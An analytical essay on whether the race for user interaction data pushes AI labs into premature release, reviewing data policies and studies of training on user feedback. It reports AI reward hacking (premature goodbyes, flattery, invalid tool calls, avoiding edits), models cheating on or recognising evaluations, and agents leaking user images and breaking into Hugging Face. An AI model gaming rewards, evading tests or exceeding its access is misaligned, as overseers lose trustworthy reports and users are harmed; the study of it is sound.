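# Does the race to collect interaction data push AI labs into premature deployment?

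## The claim and the terms it rests on

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI can train later models on records of how people use them. These records can include what the user asked, what the assistant replied, and whether the user complained, tried again or clicked a thumbs-up. Records from coding assistants can be more informative, because the software can log which edits a programmer kept and which she undid. Developers can only collect these records from a product that people already use, which gives them a reason to release early. Much safety testing happens in the weeks before a release, so developers may also have a reason to test less.

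The worry that a race for such data pushes AI labs into releasing too soon has five links:

1. Use of a released model yields data that the developer may keep and train on.
2. That data improves the model more than substitutes would, such as examples from paid experts or from other models.
3. The improvement gives the developer a lead over its rivals.
4. The lead is worth more the earlier the release.
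5. The developer finds the time by cutting tests, and not by cutting something else.

The first three make up most of what the industry calls a data flywheel, a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. The last two make this theory about competition into a claim about safety.

The claim needs all five links to hold. If each link independently has an 80% chance of holding, the claim has about a 33% chance. In practice, links can hold to different degrees, and a weak one undermines the claim nearly as much as a false one. For example, if user data improves a model too little for customers to notice, the value of an early lead hardly matters.

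The fourth link is easy to grant too quickly. A lab with an assistant already on the market collects data every day, whether or not its next model ships this month. An earlier release adds reactions to the new model's own replies, plus whatever users the new model wins from rivals in the meantime. Those fresh reactions matter most if records of the old model are a poor guide to the new one's mistakes. (Researchers call data on-policy when it comes from the same version of the model that they are training.)

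On the fifth link, a lab in a hurry can also save time by stopping training sooner, skipping product polish, hiring more testers or running tests in parallel. Labs also have other reasons to hurry, such as revenue, investors and a rival's launch date. So even if the claim is false, labs could still be testing too little for reasons other than user data.

### How developers make an assistant

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but improve as training adjusts the numbers inside it. Meta says that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, where a token is a word, part of a word, a piece of an image, or a few milliseconds of video.

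A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using examples and rewards. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies. To train it with rewards, they have it produce several replies to a prompt, score them, and make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, a program can score the replies by checking the answers. No such program exists for advice on a difficult email, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a reply is, and use its predictions as scores.

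Interaction data means records of real use of a deployed model: prompts, replies, follow-ups, ratings, and edits that users accepted or undid. In post-training, prompts supply realistic tasks for the model to practise on, and ratings can train the reward model. Complaints can also become training examples. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its reply using what the user said next, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Developers can also use the failures that users run into after release to decide what to fix and what to test for next time. Pretraining could use the same conversations as additional text, but predicting the next word makes no special use of whether the user was pleased.

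Labs can use two other kinds of data in these places instead. Expert data consists of examples, rankings or grading rules that paid annotators or specialists produce. Synthetic data consists of training examples that models or programs write or grade, with no real user involved. OpenAI lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training information, and says it increasingly uses synthetic data, for instance where real examples are sparse. It doesn't give the proportions, which the second link depends on.

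Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, make the case for users over experts. Annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting, and the supply of their judgements grows with the labelling budget. The supply of user reactions grows with use. To see how much feedback ordinary conversations hold, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations:

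| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request of a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Second attempt, with clarification or criticism | 26.51% |
| Second attempt, with nothing added | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

For each message of praise, then, there were about 21 in which the user tried again and gave some indication of what to change. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, while implicit feedback is a reaction, such as a repeated request, from which the developer infers satisfaction. The distinction matters so much to the value of the data because implicit feedback is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A user who refines a request may have found fault with the reply, or may only have worked out what she wanted after seeing it.

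Some data also combines users' prompts with feedback from paid reviewers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes human reviewers who read a subset of chats, judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then uses to improve its models. A lab that works this way needs a labelling budget as well as users, and more users alone would not give it more feedback from reviewers.

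### What testing before release involves

Pre-deployment testing consists of the safety evaluations and expert probing that a developer arranges before releasing a model or an update to the public. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring method. It might test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists try to make the model misbehave in ways that no fixed set of tasks covers. The developer's own staff do much of this testing. Outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and EquiStamp do some of it, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

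Outside testers have little time with AI models and limited access to them. In the week after OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now got days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with capped usage, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have. Companies grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

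This is weak evidence for the fifth link. The causes given in the Axios account are the pace of development, the race to market, the cost of computing and the fact that access is voluntary, and nobody in it mentions user data. Giving outsiders less time to test also doesn't establish that total testing has shrunk, since the developer's own staff may start much earlier.

More time would not fix everything either. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being tested, so testers may learn less from an extra week than they used to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company before release. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during safety testing, supports his argument. The release date therefore matters less for that kind of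 risk than the claim supposes, but it still matters a great deal for misuse by the public, which cannot begin until the public has the model.

*Shortened testing* is less testing than the developer would have chosen if user data had no value to it. *Premature release* is release before the completion of tests whose results could have changed the decision to release. A lab that drops two weeks of repeat runs to get user data sooner has shortened its testing, but its release is not premature if those runs could not have changed the decision. A lab that ships with its biological-weapons evaluation half done, purely because a competitor launched that morning, has released prematurely, but not to get user data. The claim requires that the value of user data led a lab to cut tests that could have changed its decision. Outsiders can sometimes find out which tests were unfinished on release day,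 but it is much harder to find out what the developer would have done if user data had been worthless to it.

### Whose data the labs may train on

The first link depends on permission, and permission depends mostly on the kind of account.

Consumers supply data by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) allows the company to train on what people enter into ChatGPT and its other services for individuals unless they opt out or use Temporary Chat. Google's setting is called Keep activity. While it is on, Google may train its models on a user's chats, but not on recordings of voice or live video unless the user agrees. Google stores the chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period. While the setting is off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. The equivalent setting was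 on by default for adults in the March 2025 version of Google's notice.

Meta offers less choice, at least outside Europe. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU users' exchanges with Meta AI, as it had done in other regions since launch, and that Europeans could object using a form. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that users outside Europe and Brazil could not opt out, though they could delete conversations to keep them out of future training. Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI, a qualification it added in March 2026.

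Until 2025, Anthropic differed from other labs in training on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. The change covers Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if the user allows training, and for up to 30 days, as before, if the user refuses.

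The announcement presented all this as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) supports this classification, since it permits training "unless you opt out". Even after a user opts out, the terms permit training on chats that the user rates or that the company's systems flag for safety review. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that if a user opts out later, the company stops using their stored chats for future training, but the data remains in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

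Anthropic said it wanted the data to improve abuse detection and its models' skills in coding, analysis and reasoning. That statement is weak evidence of the data's value, because a company asking for permission will naturally talk up the benefits. The decision itself is stronger evidence, since Anthropic gave up a privacy position that set it apart from its competitors and presumably would not have done so for data it thought worthless. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much it expected to gain.

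The terms are different for business customers. OpenAI trains on data from its business plans and its programming interface (API) only if the customer opts in. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software, and the opt-in rule has applied to it since March 1, 2023. The version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial customers sets the same default, with an exception for feedback and bug reports that customers choose to send. Google makes a similar promise to organisations that use Gemini through its Workspace office software, and it does not use even thumbs-down ratings to train the models behind the service.

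The first link is therefore much weaker than raw usage figures would imply. A lab that sells mainly to businesses may serve a huge amount of work and train on almost none of it by default. Coding in particular is split by account type. A freelancer's sessions on a Claude Pro plan can become training data, but the same work on an employer's commercial account normally cannot.

Labs can still learn from business use without training on it. Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, points to OpenAI's published analysis of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations. OpenAI sorted the messages by task and job title and compared them with the organisations' financial results. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software and has an interest in alarming its customers, but the point is sound, because knowing which tasks people bring to a product, and where they give up,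 helps a developer decide what to build next. A developer also needs users to get this aggregate knowledge.

Permission to train does not prove that a lab trains on much of what it collects. An accidental leak provided some evidence that consumer data does reach the training systems. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI's agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including 53 images that people had put into ChatGPT. All the images came from users who had not opted out.

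Even the lab finds it harder to establish what any particular data contributes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, one day after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted results on it. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in his work. By Chavez's account, OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from that use had helped improve its models. Two days later, after an internal review, the company ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, through training or otherwise.

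## What chat assistants gain from user conversations

The cleanest way to measure what user data contributes is to compare two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Companies seldom publish such comparisons, but Meta has published some from its own products, and university researchers have run smaller ones on public conversation logs.

### Training on heart reactions

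People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the assistant on those hearts. Users add one to only about 0.1% of replies, but Meta has so many users that this still yields plenty of examples. The team chose hearts over other signals partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. If a new user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that person being active in the second week were 8% higher, against 5% for thumbs-up. (This is only a correlation. People who enjoy chatting to an assistant may both hand out more hearts and return more often.)

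The team first built a reward model. They collected a million examples from real use, each with a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. A random million would have contained only about a thousand hearts, so the team oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. They then trained a small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability of a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

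Next they trained the assistant itself, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, on three rewards at once. A helpfulness reward model, trained on paid annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three otherwise identical versions of the assistant. Training used the best of four candidate replies to each prompt. Each reward had its own prompts, so the safety model scored replies to hostile requests and the heart model scored replies to requests from ordinary use.

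Finally, Meta ran an A/B test, in which users randomly got one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (before the A/B test) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (before the A/B test) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
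| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is far too large to be chance, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If the team used the normal scale for such reward models, the aggressive version's drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but a lab would probably not accept it for a few more heart reactions.

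The rise in "bye" is a case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The aggressive version therefore learned to say goodbye too early. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. An assistant like this could collect more hearts while driving people away. Ratings can also push an assistant towards flattery, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

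The reward model was useful even without training the assistant on it. Across ten successive versions of Meta's assistant, none trained directly on hearts, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts after release to real users. Meta could therefore use old reactions to predict, before a release, whether people would give a new model more hearts. This weakens the case for releasing early to collect reactions, at least when they are this simple.

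### What fresh conversations add

Meta's experience with AI characters, personalities that users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, suggests that fresh data can still matter. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Meta deployed the last eight after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them if they used them at all.

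Those figures overstate how much user data helped, because Meta was improving other things at the same time. For example, letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. But one test does isolate the value of fresh conversations. The team trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from those with earlier versions. The fresh prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

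Users supplied the prompts, but paid annotators did most of the grading. User reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team made annotators' preferences the main reward. They tried five kinds of user reaction, including hearts and written comments, and settled on thumbs-up and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. They used these two signals to select training examples, and described how to train on such signals directly as an open research question. A rival with as many users but no annotators would have struggled to copy the method.

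Annotators' judgements also went out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with only 57.5% of those from December, where guessing would get 50%. When the training data included December's batch, agreement was 74.2%. Both the conversations and the assistant had changed, so a company that stopped collecting data would soon have a reward model that was poor at judging between similar replies. The 0.95 correlation for hearts is consistent with this, because predicting whether a model will get more hearts on average is much easier than predicting which of two similar replies people will prefer.

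The team also ran into reward hacking. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. On internal test conversations, version 12 had won only 43.7% of comparisons, which in hindsight was a warning. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

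### Training on what users write next

A heart reaction shows that a user liked a reply but not why, while a written follow-up often gives the reason. Such follow-ups made up about a quarter of all user messages in the WildChat log, and 83% of user messages after the fifth turn of a conversation.

In the method of Jin and colleagues, the model learns to prefer a reply rewritten in light of the follow-up to its original one. It also summarises each user's history in a short description, or persona, such as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. Training adjusts the model to increase

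$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the user's request, $p$ is the persona, $y^+$ is the rewrite and $y^-$ is the original reply. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began, and the expression rises when the rewrite's fraction grows relative to the original's. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the training responds to it. Because $x$ excludes the follow-up, the model has to learn to give the better reply without first seeing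 a complaint.

The team tried this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To test it, they had OpenAI's o3 compare the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as a particular user would after reading that user's earlier conversations. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. But most of this gain did not depend on reading the feedback. When the model instead rewrote its replies from scratch, without seeing the follow-ups, and trained on those rewrites, it reached 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came from practising on real requests, and fewer than 6 came from what people said about the replies. (The follow-ups did still help to pick out which requests to practise on.)

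The feedback added almost nothing on standard tests, which involve no particular user. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's replies beat a reference model's, as judged by another model and corrected for length. Rewriting scored 35.2% with the feedback and 34.7% without it. In a second method, the model wrote 64 candidate replies to each prompt and a reward model chose among them. This scored 77.9% when the reward model used the persona and 77.0% when it did not. Nearly all of the large improvement over the starting model, which scored 20.9%, came from combining real prompts with a general-purpose reward model.

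The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Without a reward model to throw out bad rewrites, almost nine tenths of the gain on the user-based tests disappeared.

In the most impressive result, average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but no real users took part in that experiment. Jin and colleagues found no public log of people working through hard problems with a model, so they took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems and simulated a user who pointed out the faulty step. Human annotators had already identified that step by checking each solution line by line, so the data is closer to expert data than to interaction data. The experiment shows that a model can gain skill when someone accurately identifies its mistakes, but few people who ask a chatbot for help with maths can do that.

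Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, managed without rewrites, personas or reward models. In their method, called self-distillation, a model takes a logged reply and computes the probability of each token twice, once as normal and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

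where $o$ is the follow-up and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that point. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have said only yes or no. Given the complaint, the words after "YES" become less probable, so $A_i$ is negative for them and training makes them rarer. If the user simply changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

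The team trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same number of WildChat conversations picked at random:

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
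| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With filtering, every score rose by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Without filtering, the gains were smaller and the maths and coding score fell slightly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding even with filtered data.

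People's complaints about the logged replies helped Qwen3 even though those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, older models from another company. A lab can get gains of this size without releasing its newest model, although it might gain more from complaints about that model's own mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues used only simulated users when they tested learning from a model's own live conversations.

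### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got worse results from users' follow-up messages. They took conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies. They gave it the complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies, and repeated the experiment with conversations from a second public log.

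On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written for testing, using the complaint raised scores in three of the four cases. Vicuna's score with the WildChat data rose from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which consists of longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaint lowered scores in all four cases. Mistral with the WildChat data did worst, scoring 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. One explanation the team offers is that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

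*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. A vegan version is better for that user, but a model that trains on it might start giving vegan recipes to everybody. In the same paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted real complaints and classified only 47.9% as containing anything that should apply to everyone who makes the same request.

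Still, Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that researchers have underrated user feedback. They had models revise real replies that users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. With the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems and Qwen3-8B fixed 53%. Without it, they fixed 70% and 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. If model judges so often miss a real correction, studies that rely on them will underestimate what users contribute.

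This is a good reason to distrust small differences between judged scores, but a less convincing answer to the WildBench results. A judge that overlooks corrections could hide an improvement, but it's hard to see how that would produce a 20-point drop on new questions. The figures for real conversations are also shaky, because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human check (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team also tested whether models can use a complaint immediately, which is easier than learning something general from it.

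### Thanks for failed work

Praise also misleads, since people often thank an assistant out of politeness or because they can't tell that it has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions, using 127 runs that each simulated up to a year. Each simulated day, a small Qwen3 model (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) worked through tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

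In most runs, the model had to buy products in a simulated online shop. When it was trained on the shop's own scoring, its score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp also built a separate model to score users' reactions, but its second version counted polite give-ups as successes. It gave the top score to a shopper who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, although the assistant had bought nothing for them. Three of the five runs with that scoring model collapsed after a single night of training on such scores, and the assistant more or less stopped buying anything.

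Across 97 runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons in the first two weeks had a rank correlation of -0.81 with its exam score at the end of that period. Kongsilp warns that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures. The correlation weakens to -0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome as judge. The first night gives better evidence because every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a reader of reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

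A third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. It mistook only 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, down from 15.8%. But this didn't help when users were mistaken. In a customer-service simulation, customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the assistant had done what they asked. They sincerely thanked it for failures, and about 80% of the lessons the reader accepted were failed attempts. After training on these lessons, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true successes also cut the rate, to 13%, so users' mistakes don't explain the whole decline.

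Users can also praise a reply because it is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose replies drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that many of the users were praising the model for answering something it should have refused. Meta's hearts had a similar bias, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to limit unsafe replies.

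### How well small models predict large ones

Most of these training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Meta's production systems were larger, at 70 billion, but they were built on Llama models from 2024, which are far less capable than today's best assistants.

Frontier models may gain less from user conversations. Gemini 3 Flash gained 19 points from seeing complaints, while the much weaker Qwen3-8B gained 27, because Gemini could already find most of the problems by itself. As models improve, they should be able to anticipate more of what users would tell them.

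On the other hand, academic researchers can often improve a model by training it to imitate a much better one. In the New York University experiments, imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies to randomly chosen prompts raised Mistral's WildBench score from -19 to 56, a far larger gain than any from feedback. A frontier lab that already has the best model cannot do this, so user corrections may be worth more to it relative to other ways of improving its model.

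Large labs also have far more conversations to learn from, and variety seems to help. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from 10. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat. It matched or beat conventional reward models, and it too improved with more users. But both teams used a public log that any lab can download, and their comparisons were too small to show much about whether a hundred million users are better than ten million.

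The collapses in the nightly training runs probably won't happen at large labs. These labs mix user data with much other data and can compare a new version with the old one before releasing it, while Kongsilp's models sometimes learned from a handful of examples with nobody checking. But the problem of customers who cannot see the outcome depends on the task, not the size of the model, and may well get worse as people give assistants longer and more specialised work that they cannot check themselves.

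### Tone, fit and skill

The best evidence is for improvements in tone, and it comes from large models and real users. The effects were big enough for a company to care about, with 28% more hearts in one product and double-digit gains in depth from some updates of the other. After training on hearts, Meta's assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Tone may be most of what matters to a company that sells companionship, but it matters much less to someone choosing an assistant for legal research.

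User conversations also make replies fit requests better, though by less than the headline results suggest. The follow-ups in the WildChat experiment added just under 6 points to the win rate, on top of what the model gained from practising on the same requests. Much of the potential lies in learning about individuals. When Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, their trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges. But the next user may want long answers. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by splitting each follow-up into corrections that any valid answer must satisfy, optional preferences, and remarks with nothing to learn from. Only the corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a second component determines when a preference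 applies.

Gains in skill are the smallest and least reliable. On tests of maths, coding and knowledge, the self-distillation method changed the two Qwen models' scores by between -1.2 and +1.5 points. Tuning for conversation can also reduce skill. The last version of Meta's character model before its public launch scored 50.5% on a standard maths test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. Meta had relied mostly on internal testers until then, so real users were not the main cause. The company accepted the loss because it was optimising for engagement. The only sizeable gain in reasoning, 5.3 points, required feedback that correctly located each mistake, which ordinary users seldom provide in conversation.

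## What coding agents gain from user reactions

Programmers' reactions to a coding tool are easier to interpret than hearts or complaints in a chat. A programmer accepts a suggested line or keeps typing, and she keeps an agent's edits or undoes them. She can usually run the code too, so she is less likely to do what the customers in Kongsilp's simulation did and thank the assistant for failed work. These reactions are also far more plentiful than hearts, because she can hardly use the tool without giving them.

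Developers can accept a suggestion without judging it to be good. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come after a longer gap since the previous suggestion, perhaps because developers had more time to consider them. A programmer may also keep code with a bug she won't notice for weeks.

### Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

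Cursor, a code editor, has two models that learn from live use. One, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor. She accepts the edit by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Tab has to decide whether to suggest anything at all, since wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. An early version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, used a separate small model for this, which hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's reward instead. In the team's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

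$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Tab therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor releases a version of Tab, trains it on users' reactions and releases the next version. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

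Those two figures nearly cancel out. Suppose users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. Over the same amount of work, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would accept about 25 of them. Tab interrupted people less often, which matters in a tool they use all day, but the figures don't show that it produced more code they could use.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

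Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer, who directs the agent and decides whether the result will do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how they added real users to the training of Composer 1.5:

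1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. The team uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

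The whole loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. An agent uses a tool, such as a command that opens a file, by writing a call in a set format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

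The other case of reward hacking was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer lost no reward for code it hadn't written. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. It adjusted the reward function until the editing rate stabilised.

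Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more of a risk but also easier to catch, because real users who need working code will object when a model cheats, while in a simulation it just gets a higher score. That is plausible for broken tool calls. But Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and a company that watched only the reward could have missed them for longer.

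### Why reactions to the newest model are worth more

Cursor releases so often because its training method works best with on-policy data. The method, called policy gradient, adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that most increases the average reward $J$. That direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is a suggestion, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current model makes that suggestion. In effect, training makes each suggestion more or less likely according to its reward. Cursor estimates the expression by averaging over suggestions that people have seen, which only works if those suggestions came from the current model. After each update, the suggestions already collected come from a slightly different model,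 so Cursor has to release the new version to get more reactions.

Suppose a model keeps suggesting an outdated function and users keep rejecting it. Training on those rejections soon stops the model from suggesting it. More records of the same rejection then teach the model very little, and the old records contain no reactions to whatever it suggests instead.

The Composer team adds two practical reasons to use on-policy data. Individual reactions are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress even with on-policy data, and older data would make progress harder still. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

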